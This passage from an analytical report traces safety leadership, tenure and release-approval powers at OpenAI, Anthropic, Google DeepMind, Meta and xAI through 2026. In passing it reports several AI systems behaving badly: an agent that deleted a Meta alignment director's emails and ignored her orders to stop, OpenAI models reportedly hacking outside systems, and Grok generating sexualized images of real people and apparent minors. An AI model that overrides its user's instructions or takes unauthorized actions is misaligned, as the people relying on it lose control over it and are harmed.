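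Schulman's exit, unlike Leike's, does not seem to have led OpenAI to close a team. The company also does not appear to have announced who would lead alignment next.

### Miles Brundage and AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage was OpenAI's senior advisor for AGI Readiness. He told the company's executives and directors how prepared it was for more capable AI and what was missing, and his team also studied how prepared the rest of the world was. The post was purely advisory, but it gave him direct access to the board.

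He had been at OpenAI for more than six years, first as a policy researcher and then as head of policy research. His teams had started the company's external red teaming program, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its release, and had led the work on its first system cards. But Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that OpenAI had narrowed his job over time. He had once worked on safety testing and current policy questions, but by 2024 he dealt only with preparations for AGI.

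On October 23, 2024, Brundage announced that he would leave that Friday. He gave three reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* and said that he could not easily rank them. He had too little time and freedom to publish on the subjects he cared about. He wanted to be, and to seem, less biased than someone on an AI company's payroll. He had also done much of what he set out to do, since he had told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to fix.

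Brundage's first reason was less of an accusation than press accounts made it sound. Meyer wrote that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what Brundage could publish. Brundage wrote that some limits were reasonable at a company and that he had helped write OpenAI's, but that they had become too much "for me". Although he had not always agreed with how OpenAI applied them, he did not say that it had suppressed any particular finding.

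Journalists also widely repeated his statement that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that whether the labs were on course to be ready when AGI arrived was a separate question. He was uncertain about that, but thought the remaining gaps were large enough to occupy him for the rest of his career.

OpenAI had recently hired more senior policy staff, and Brundage had lost his economic research group to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Meyer suggested that this may have finally prompted Brundage to leave, but Brundage did not mention it as a reason and did not immediately respond to Meyer's questions. Losing this group meant that OpenAI had started taking Brundage's team apart before he announced his exit, so his departure may not have been the only reason it closed the team.

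Brundage, rather than OpenAI, explained what would happen to the team. The economists moved under Chatterji, the other staff joined various teams, and Brundage worked with Joshua Achiam to move some projects to the mission alignment team Achiam was building. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported Brundage's plan to do independent policy research and was confident he would "raise the bar" for policymaking. The company offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because accepting might compromise his independence or make people doubt it.

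After the closure, other employees could continue the research, but OpenAI did not name anyone to take over Brundage's job of telling the board where the company was unprepared. His tenure as senior advisor cannot be calculated from the public record because he did not say when it began.

### Joshua Achiam and mission alignment

Altman announced on September 25, 2024 that Achiam would lead a new mission alignment team. Murati announced her departure the same day, so the appointment attracted little attention. Achiam had joined OpenAI in 2017 and worked on AI safety as a research scientist.

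OpenAI's Superalignment and mission alignment teams used the word "alignment" in different senses. Superalignment was trying to make AI systems do what people intend, while mission alignment was trying to keep OpenAI, and the public's understanding of it, in line with the company's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. Gizmodo wrote in 2026 that mission alignment "seems to have been the successor" to Superalignment, and Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'*, described it as a team working on the safety of OpenAI's models. Both made a natural mistake, given the team's name and Achiam's background.

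OpenAI (2026) described Achiam's work as helping the company with "defining and evangelizing the mission". In October 2025, for example, he appeared with Kwon at an OpenAI Forum event to explain what the company's new corporate structure meant for its future. Data Phoenix reported that the team also checked whether OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with the mission. This work has some bearing on safety, but it is very different from experiments on controlling a superintelligence.

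The size and timing of the teams also count against the idea that mission alignment was Superalignment's successor. Superalignment had about 25 people when it closed and a public promise of compute, while mission alignment had about seven people and no such promise. OpenAI created mission alignment four months after closing Superalignment, whose researchers had by then moved to other research teams. AGI Readiness is the only team known to have handed projects to Achiam, so it is the best candidate for mission alignment's predecessor.

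OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in early 2026. Later articles give February as the date, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the news around February 11, reported that it had happened "in recent weeks", so January is also possible. Achiam had led the team for about 16 months, longer than any head of preparedness had held that job. His tenure is little evidence of how long OpenAI keeps its alignment researchers in charge, because he had a different kind of job.

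OpenAI moved the team's staff elsewhere in the company and made Achiam its chief futurist. According to Data Phoenix, the company described the team as a "support function", said that its members would do similar work in their new teams, and called the change a routine reorganization. That explanation is plausible for a group of seven. It is less clear who now checks whether OpenAI's decisions fit its mission, since work that everyone is responsible for can easily go undone.

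As chief futurist, Achiam studied how AI would change the world. The new title did not put him in charge of safety work, so his time as a safety executive, if he was one, ended when OpenAI disbanded the team. OpenAI's page for an event on February 26 gives his new title, but the biography below it still lists him as head of mission alignment.

He held the new job for only about five months. Sources date his exit differently, mainly because they describe different moments. He told colleagues on Tuesday, July 7, 2026 that he would leave later that month, according to AInauten News' *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of a Wired report. Gizmodo wrote a few days later that he had resigned "four days ago", which points to July 6 or 7. Axios mentioned his exit in August alongside several new ones, which could suggest he had only just announced it. The best date for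 the announcement is July 7, the same week that Heidecke told staff about his own departure.

Achiam gave no single reason for leaving. AInauten News reported that he had been at OpenAI for nearly nine years and planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major labs. OpenAI did not name a new chief futurist when he left.

### Mia Glaese and the post of head of alignment

Mia Glaese later took the post that Leike and Schulman had held, and was head of alignment by July 2026. OpenAI does not seem to have announced when she took over, which leaves a gap of up to 23 months in the public record after Schulman left in August 2024. Somebody may have led the work throughout that period without a public announcement.

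In August, a month after Glaese's promotion, Axios cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization" when news came out that those models had hacked outside systems. The reports do not show whether the reorganization made the problem worse. OpenAI does not appear to have named a separate head of alignment since the promotion, and Glaese may be doing both jobs.

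## Anthropic's responsible scaling officers and research leads

Anthropic has had two Responsible Scaling Officers since it created the post in 2023, both of them co-founders. OpenAI has had three heads of preparedness and two vacancies in about the same time. Anthropic's officer has more formal authority than OpenAI's heads of preparedness had, because the chief executive needs the officer's agreement on important decisions about models. Even so, Anthropic dropped the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, 16 months after the second officer took the post.

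### The officer's written powers

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023. It required stricter safeguards for more capable models through AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The board was to approve the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance.

The second version, from October 2024, expanded the officer's duties and ended the board's advance approval. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical. Under the second version, Anthropic could release a model if its abilities were far enough from the next danger threshold, or if it had crossed that threshold and the required safeguards were in place. An officer who doubted a release could therefore point to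 a specific missing safeguard.

The current version, in effect since July 8, 2026, requires a broader assessment. Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report on the company's released models and its riskiest internal ones. The report must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect plans to develop or release models.

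Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* shows how much judgment the responsible scaling officer has to use. Its case on misaligned AI rests on eight claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere is "very unlikely". Another is that if a model did have this problem, Anthropic's protections would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, and the officer has to decide whether that is good enough.

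The officer also approves relevant decisions between reports, handles complaints that the company has broken the policy, and decides how to interpret it. Another duty is overseeing whether the work gets enough resources, and the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team had no comparable role. But this oversight gives the officer less power than controlling a budget would, and the policy sets no minimum level of resources.

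The policy also has no procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. Read literally, it lets either of them stop a plan by refusing to approve it. But it describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff" and does not specify who appoints the officer, whom the officer reports to or how long the term lasts. A chief executive might therefore be able to replace an officer who disagreed.

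### The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors. After the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve a Risk Report, they must promptly share it and their decision with the board and the Trust. The directors can object, but the two executives don't normally need their approval.

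The board and the Trust must both approve the report when a decision depends heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that its own models add little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. For example, Anthropic might want to release a model that could help a small team make a biological weapon, even though the company's filters cannot reliably prevent this, because two rivals already sell similar models with weaker filters. The policy does not specify who decides whether the argument plays a big enough part to require approval. That may well be the officer's decision, since the officer makes judgment calls on interpretation.

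The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the responsible scaling officer, Jared Kaplan, propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Amodei is also a director, so he can vote on his own proposals. Kaplan was not among the seven directors listed in a May organization chart by Palazzolo (2026).

In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must now get the Trust's approval for the reviewers and brief it regularly (Anthropic, 2026). Staff can report possible violations to an executive who does not work under the responsible scaling officer, and a complaint about the officer's own conduct must go to at least one director.

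### Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief technology officer at the time, was the first Responsible Scaling Officer. If he took the post when the policy took effect, he held it for about 13 months.

Anthropic reviewed that first year and found a few lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests didn't use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, which could make the model look less dangerous than it was. The company concluded that the lapses posed minimal risk. It dealt with the late tests partly by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, explaining that short deadlines led to rushed work. That argument is reasonable, but the change also shows how a company that writes its own rules can respond to a breach by relaxing them.

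In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Kaplan, its chief science officer, would succeed McCandlish. Kaplan almost certainly still holds the post. Anthropic's current policy does not name the officer, but the company does not appear to have announced a successor. *Jared Kaplan*, a Neuronfeed profile from around mid-2026, also lists him in the role. That gives him nearly 26 months in the post so far, almost three times as long as Madry led preparedness at OpenAI.

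Both men held the post alongside another senior job, whereas preparedness was the main job of OpenAI's heads of preparedness. Anthropic seems to have recognized that the work needed someone full-time. The website AI Productivity reported that when Anthropic appointed Kaplan, it was also hiring a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the work across teams. Anthropic does not appear to have publicly named anyone to that position, and may have filled it quietly, divided the duties or dropped the idea. The need for such a person has probably grown with the company's staff, which Palazzolo put at around 3,000 in May 2026, up from roughly 300 in December 2023.

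### A co-founder as the safety executive

Kaplan would be harder to push aside than Madry or Scandinaro. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its stock market listing, describes a special share that gives a company owned by the seven co-founders, including Kaplan, 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters. The main exception is the election of the directors chosen by the Trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and can overrule the Trust if the employees vote with them.

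These votes do not guarantee that Kaplan will keep the officer's post, which Anthropic has already moved from one founder to another. But if Amodei replaced him for refusing to approve a release, Kaplan would still be one of the seven people behind that share. OpenAI could remove Madry with an internal announcement, and Madry had no comparable position to object from. A founder can therefore refuse the chief executive with less risk to his own influence.

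The same position makes Kaplan less independent. He presumably owns a lot of Anthropic stock, so a long delay could cost him a lot of money. As chief science officer, he also helps lead the research behind the models he has to judge. Critics of OpenAI's 2026 merger objected to putting safety staff under research managers, and at Anthropic Kaplan holds both roles. His best-known paper, which he co-wrote at OpenAI, showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. Much of the industry's case for building larger models rests on that finding.

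He has also worked with Amodei for years. All seven founders came from OpenAI, and people who start a company together tend to agree on its basic strategy. If the two men nearly always agree about releases, requiring both signatures adds little protection. A hired officer with no stock and a fixed term might disagree more often, but would need strong support from the board to keep the job.

### The dropped promise to pause

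Before 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, removed that language. Kaplan defended the change and probably helped propose it, since proposing policy updates is one of the responsible scaling officer's duties.

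Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot keep the world safe by pausing alone. If it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It therefore moved its most demanding standards into recommendations for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model.

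The company's second reason, which bears more directly on the officer, is that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Kaplan would have felt this incentive more than most, as both the officer responsible for honest risk assessments and a founder who would lose from a pause. Removing the automatic consequences may make it easier for him to admit that a model is dangerous.

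Williams and Freund accept much of this reasoning but think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits high risk but defends the release is unlikely to cause the same reaction. They also argue that Anthropic could have made other promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

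Some critics feel misled about how firm the promise had been. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. In October 2024 the company broadened this exception to cover cases where a competitor was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite and explained it in a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter replied that Karnofsky's own statements had been fine, but that other Anthropic employees had never told the commenter that the commitment depended on what competitors did.

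Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay. It applies if Anthropic builds a model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model soon. Anthropic must then hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The promise does not apply if a rival is two months behind. The company therefore has to judge its competitors' progress, often with little information, which makes the officer's power to interpret the policy more important.

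Kaplan had been in the post since 2024, so turnover did not cause the change. Anthropic has revised the policy seven times since the version it published when he took over. Some revisions added oversight, such as the Trust's new powers, while others removed requirements. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, and that May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to protect against. A long-serving officer can protect a rule if he believes in it, but he is also well placed to persuade the board to change it.

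As with OpenAI's 2025 framework, the loss of a fixed rule probably leaves the safety executive with less influence. Kaplan could once tell Amodei that releasing a model would break a public promise, but now has to argue from his own judgment of the risk.

### The delays of November 2026

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic slowed down anyway. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch, Amodei revealed on November 30 that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a gap of at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

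The policy may have played a part. Earlier in November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated a section of it, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and presents them as demonstrating principles he wants in law. Anthropic had said in April that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it.

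The delays show that Anthropic was willing to slow down without waiting for everyone else, which weakens the strongest version of the argument for dropping the promise but does not refute it. A six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended halt, and Amodei still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. Investors did not seem to mind. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news.

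Critics had wanted much more. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, which published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), joined prominent figures in accusing Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. A short delay in training does not answer that accusation, especially if Anthropic then continues with the same plan.

Kaplan's part in the decision is not public. He may have asked for the delay, or approved it after Amodei had already decided on it. If he asked for it, that would be good evidence that he had practical authority, which is otherwise hard to find in the public record of his tenure. Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed any case in which its responsible scaling officer refused to approve a model.

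### Jan Leike and the alignment researchers

Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, soon after resigning from OpenAI, to lead alignment research. If he is still in that role, he has held it for about two and a half years, far longer than he led Superalignment.

Leike's current post is uncertain. In September 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) identified Evan Hubinger as the company's alignment science lead. Leike might have moved to a broader job, he might share the role with Hubinger, or Hubinger's title might cover only part of the work. There is no sign that Leike has left Anthropic, but his time at the company may be longer than his time in the role.

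Nolan's article also shows that a research team can be stable without being satisfied. Jacob Coxon, an engineer who worked on training models, had resigned and accused Anthropic of being locked in a race to build superintelligence first. Hubinger publicly agreed that people at the company really believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system and was not clearly on track to develop one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems.

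Leike criticized OpenAI publicly only after he had resigned. Hubinger and Marks spoke while still employed at Anthropic, which suggests that its researchers have more freedom to voice concerns. Anthropic also promises in its policy not to use contracts to discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Hubinger and Marks can criticize a plan, but neither has the responsible scaling officer's power to withhold approval.

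### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

For about a year, Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, which studied how to prevent people from misusing the company's models. He resigned in February 2026, within days of Scandinaro's move to OpenAI.

In his public farewell letter, Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, at Anthropic and in society. He wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He also warned that the world was in peril, and not only because of AI.

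Some coverage made the letter sound more specific than it was. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) applied the remark about pressure to the safety team, though Sharma had written about the organization as a whole. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* interpreted the letter as suggesting that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles. This is plausible, but people can find it hard to live up to their values even when those values haven't declined.

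Sharma's letter is good evidence that the head of an important safety team felt this pressure, but not of how much authority he had. He did not identify a decision he opposed, a model he thought Anthropic should have held back, or the source of the pressure, and he did not say whether his team had given in to it. He may have been protecting colleagues or confidential information, or he may have meant a general unease that no single decision had caused.

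Anthropic published the rewritten policy about two weeks after he resigned. The letter does not mention the policy, and there is no public evidence that the rewrite led him to leave. However, the company must have been working on the rewrite while he was still there, and he could have known about it. Anthropic does not appear to have announced who took over his team.

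## Safety leaders at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's safety leaders seem to have stayed in their posts longer than OpenAI's, though Google reorganized DeepMind in August 2026. Meta broke up its responsible AI team in 2023 and later assigned alignment work to a new lab. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, three safety leads left within weeks of each other around the end of 2025, and the cofounder in charge of safety left in February 2026.

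### Legg, Dragan and Shah at Google DeepMind

Shane Legg, who cofounded DeepMind in 2010, is its chief AGI scientist. He also leads its AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from future systems, according to Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibility & Safety*. The page does not give his start date as the council's leader, so his exact tenure in that role is unknown, though it is much shorter than his 16 years at DeepMind.

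In February 2024, Google created an AI Safety and Alignment organization inside DeepMind and put Anca Dragan in charge. She had worked at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, and kept running an AI safety lab at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. Her organization included a new AGI safety team alongside an existing group called Scalable Alignment. It also worked on everyday problems, such as chatbots giving harmful medical advice or amplifying bias. At OpenAI that spring, Leike and Weng each led work on part of this range of problems.

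In August 2024, an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, *AI Safety...Ok Doomer* (2024), introduced Dragan as the company's lead for AI safety and alignment. She was still at DeepMind in July 2025, when she gave a talk at a machine learning conference, *What to optimize for*, that touched on her work on Gemini, Google's main family of models. An undated profile, *Anca Dragan*, on the website of the research organization FAR.AI gives her title as director of AI safety and alignment. The dated evidence confirms her title only up to August 2024 and her employment only up to July 2025. If she still holds the post, she has had it for nearly 34 months, longer than Kaplan has been Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

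Rohin Shah leads research on the longer-term dangers. FAR.AI lists him as AGI Safety & Alignment Team Lead at Google DeepMind but gives no dates, so his tenure cannot be calculated either.

### Who approves a release at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has a second review group, the Responsibility and Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, chair it. The council checks research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI Principles, the company's public statement of how it will use the technology. Google DeepMind describes the council as "advising and partnering with research and product teams", which suggests its role is advisory.

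The company's Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, gives the councils more power than that. Under the 2025 version, a model that reaches a critical capability level, such as the ability to give serious help with a weapon of mass destruction, can go on general release only after a governance body finds its safety case adequate. The framework names both councils as examples of such bodies. On paper, the councils can therefore decide on such a release, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot do.

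That authority belongs to a committee, however, and the framework doesn't specify which committee handles which model. Legg's influence over decisions may be large or small. Ibrahim also helps run the business whose projects she reviews, a conflict of interest much like Kaplan's at Anthropic. Dragan and Shah lead people who study the risks and build safeguards, but neither position is known to include the right to block a model. Google does not appear to have disclosed a case in which either council refused a release.

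The rules the councils apply can also change while their leaders stay the same. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI Principles a commitment not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. The Responsibility and Safety Council could no longer tell a team that a surveillance project broke a specific public promise, and had to rely on the broader principles that remained. As with Anthropic's promise to pause, the change weakened a safety reviewer's position.

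### Google's reorganization in 2026

On August 5, 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). Kavukcuoglu reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and does not have Hassabis's old title.

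Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan (*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026) that the lab was losing some of its independence and that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. One of them said Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research freedom.

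The main change for the safety leaders is who can settle a dispute. If Dragan's staff had wanted to hold back a Gemini model in July, Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive, could have supported them against the engineers building it. Since August, the executive who oversees Gemini has also run the lab and reports to Pichai, who is responsible for the rest of Google too. Hassabis also wanted Gemini to succeed, which makes the difference smaller. He may still have influence as chairman, but the engineers were unsure how much.

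Kavukcuoglu also took over at a time when delay was unusually damaging. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, and by August it had missed several release dates. The engineers blamed the company's failure to prioritize coding, so the delays are little evidence of how much power the safety councils had. But they do suggest that anyone who asked for more weeks of testing that summer would have met resistance.

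Later in August, DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) that Google also planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind in early September and into its global affairs organization, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to find risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear that the team would lose access, but it draws on a Wall Street Journal report and so does not independently confirm the story.

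Judging by its name, the team is probably that of King, the vice president for responsibility, so the headline's phrase "AI safety team" is misleading if readers take it to mean Dragan's organization. There is no sign that the alignment researchers left DeepMind. If King's staff did move, King, who co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council, may now work outside the lab whose projects the council reviews.

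In April 2024 Google had argued for the opposite arrangement. Its *Building for our AI future* announced that the Responsible AI teams in its research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to a central trust and safety group. Some of the people who moved in 2024 may have moved again in 2026, but the reports do not show whether they did.

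The 2024 argument is still a good one, and OpenAI made much the same case for its merger. An analyst in global affairs who hears that an unfinished Gemini model has become much better at finding security flaws may have to make a formal request to another division and wait until the model is nearly finished.

The 2026 move also has an advantage, since a team outside DeepMind does not depend on Kavukcuoglu for its budget and promotions. But the team now depends on executives who have to defend Google to governments, and they may not want an alarming test result in writing while arguing against a new law.

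OpenAI had put its safety staff under a research executive weeks earlier, and critics said this would make them less independent. At Google, employees feared the same result from a move in the other direction. Both objections can be right, because both teams' new managers have a reason to want mild findings.

### Alex Turner's resignation

Alex Turner resigned in June 2026 after more than two years as a researcher on DeepMind's safety team. He said the trigger was a deal, signed in April, that allowed the US Defense Department to use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider the deal.

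Turner's campaign inside the company began over a different customer, the Department of Homeland Security. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that in January, after federal agents had shot and killed at least two people, he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within the department. He tried to persuade the company to stop, and the campaign then broadened. He also sought the support of Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, but Nolan reports that months of effort produced no results.

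Turner did not lead the safety team, so his exit does not count as turnover among safety leaders. He was also protesting the company's choice of customers, not how DeepMind tests or aligns its models. His exit does show a limit on what safety staff could influence. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer must check that major contracts are consistent with the company's policy. Google's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews "collaborations", which might include a defense contract, but it is not publicly known whether the council reviewed this one.

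### Why Google DeepMind's tenures look long

Long tenure could mean that Google's safety posts carry more authority than OpenAI's, but this is mostly a guess without an example of a model that Dragan or Shah delayed. The councils' power to approve releases gives the explanation some support, since people have less reason to leave a job in which others must listen to them. But that power belongs to the councils, and Dragan's and Shah's own authority is about as unclear as that of OpenAI's heads of safety systems.

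Legg's case is simpler to explain because he is a founder, as Kaplan is at Anthropic, and companies rarely reassign founders the way OpenAI reassigned Madry.

The size of the company probably matters too. Google can fund safety research from its other businesses, and it has enough layers of management to reorganize without affecting the heads of research groups. In 2024 and 2026 it moved whole teams between divisions. Similar changes at OpenAI, which is much smaller, often eliminated someone's job. Dragan's second job at Berkeley may also help her stay at Google, because she can do work there that would not fit at Google, whereas Brundage left OpenAI partly to publish more freely.

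Some turnover could have gone unreported because of less press attention, particularly below Dragan's level. That explanation is less convincing for 2026, because Fortune covered the resignation of Turner, who had no leadership title, and described a long series of other exits from DeepMind. Its reporters would probably have noticed if Dragan or Legg had left before August. In 2024 and 2025, reporters had more dramatic events to cover at OpenAI and could more easily have missed a quiet change of duties at DeepMind, which the undated profiles would not reveal either.

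Founder status and company size therefore explain the pattern better than the strength of the posts does, though the evidence for all of this is thin.

### Meta

Candela led the technical strategy for responsible AI at Facebook, now Meta, before he joined OpenAI. In November 2023, after he had left, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, as The Information first reported. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said this would bring them closer to the development of its main products, much the same reason OpenAI gave for its own merger in 2026.

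Meta went further than OpenAI because it split up its team instead of moving it intact. That also eliminated the team leader's position, and a central leader can raise problems that affect several products at once.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, created Meta Superintelligence Labs in the summer of 2025 and put Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, in charge. Summer Yue, who had also worked at Scale AI, became its director of alignment. Her job became widely known in February 2026, when she wrote on X that an AI agent had started deleting her emails and ignored her instructions to stop. Public sources do not give a clear start date for her role or confirm that she still held it in December 2026. If she began when the lab opened and was still in the role in February, she had served for at least seven months by then.

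Alignment at Meta is therefore part of the laboratory that builds the models, which Wang runs. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 assigns the review of a model's risk to senior decision-makers and does not reserve a vote for a head of safety or alignment. Yue's role in releases is probably advisory, and her practical authority would depend heavily on Wang.

### The safety leads who left xAI

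xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which is built into Musk's social network, X. In January 2026, users were asking Grok to alter photographs of real women so that they appeared undressed, and it often complied. It also produced about 23,000 sexualized images that seemed to show children, according to an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that appears in The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations.

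CNN reported that xAI's safety team was already small compared with its competitors' and had lost several people in the weeks before the scandal. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* names three of them. Vincent Stark was head of product safety. Norman Mu led safety work on reasoning and on post-training, the stage at which developers teach a trained language model how to respond to people. Alex Chen led work on the model's personality and behavior. All three announced their departures on X without giving a reason.

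Their start dates are not public, but Mu had probably led the safety team for at least four months. He wrote in his farewell post that he had led it through its first official risk management framework, which xAI published in August 2025, and its first model cards, which describe a model's tests and limits. The three exits came no later than January, when CNN reported the team's losses, though some later accounts place them in February, alongside those of two xAI cofounders.

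The departures came before the scandal. In The Verge's *What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (2026), a former employee said that Grok's turn toward sexual content was partly due to xAI letting the safety team go, and that little review of the models remained. The same article quotes the statement "Safety is a dead org at xAI." A second former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, which summarizes the same reporting.

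Both sources were anonymous former employees who may have had grievances. The three leads also did not mention being dismissed in their announcements, which casts some doubt on the claim that xAI let the team go. The leads may have left under pressure, or the source may have meant other members of the team.

It is at least as likely that the departures and the images had a common cause. A person with knowledge of xAI told CNN that Musk had pushed back against guardrails for Grok, and The Decoder's source said he saw safety measures as censorship. If both accounts are right, his views gave safety staff a reason to leave and xAI a reason to loosen Grok's restrictions, and Grok might have produced the same images even if all three had stayed. Musk and xAI said they removed illegal material, permanently suspended accounts and worked with law enforcement where necessary.

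These accounts are also the best available evidence of who decides on releases at xAI. Musk seems to make those decisions, with few people in a position to refuse him.

### Jimmy Ba and the SpaceX takeover

Jimmy Ba, a cofounder of xAI, led its research and safety efforts. He announced on February 10, 2026 that he was leaving, a day after another cofounder, Tony Wu, did the same, according to Nolan's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). xAI launched in July 2023, so Ba could have overseen safety for up to 31 months, but it is unclear whether he did so from the start.

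Ba was responsible for both research and safety at xAI, as Glaese has been at OpenAI since July 2026. His departure shows that being a founder does not always keep a safety executive in place. Anthropic's seven founders vote together through a special share, whereas Musk controlled xAI, and half of xAI's founders had left by the week Ba did.

Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had just announced that it was acquiring xAI. At least 11 engineers and two cofounders said that week that they were leaving, Ha reported in *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (2026). Musk said that xAI had parted with some people in order to work faster. He divided the company into four main areas: the main Grok model and its voice version, coding, images and video, and Macrohard, a project to imitate entire companies in software. None of the four was dedicated to safety, which suggests that safety no longer had a leader of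 the same rank as the heads of the product areas, although each area could have had its own safety staff.

Ba has no confirmed successor as head of safety, and it is unclear who is responsible for safety work under SpaceX. The change of owner may have mattered less than it would at another lab, because Musk also runs SpaceX.

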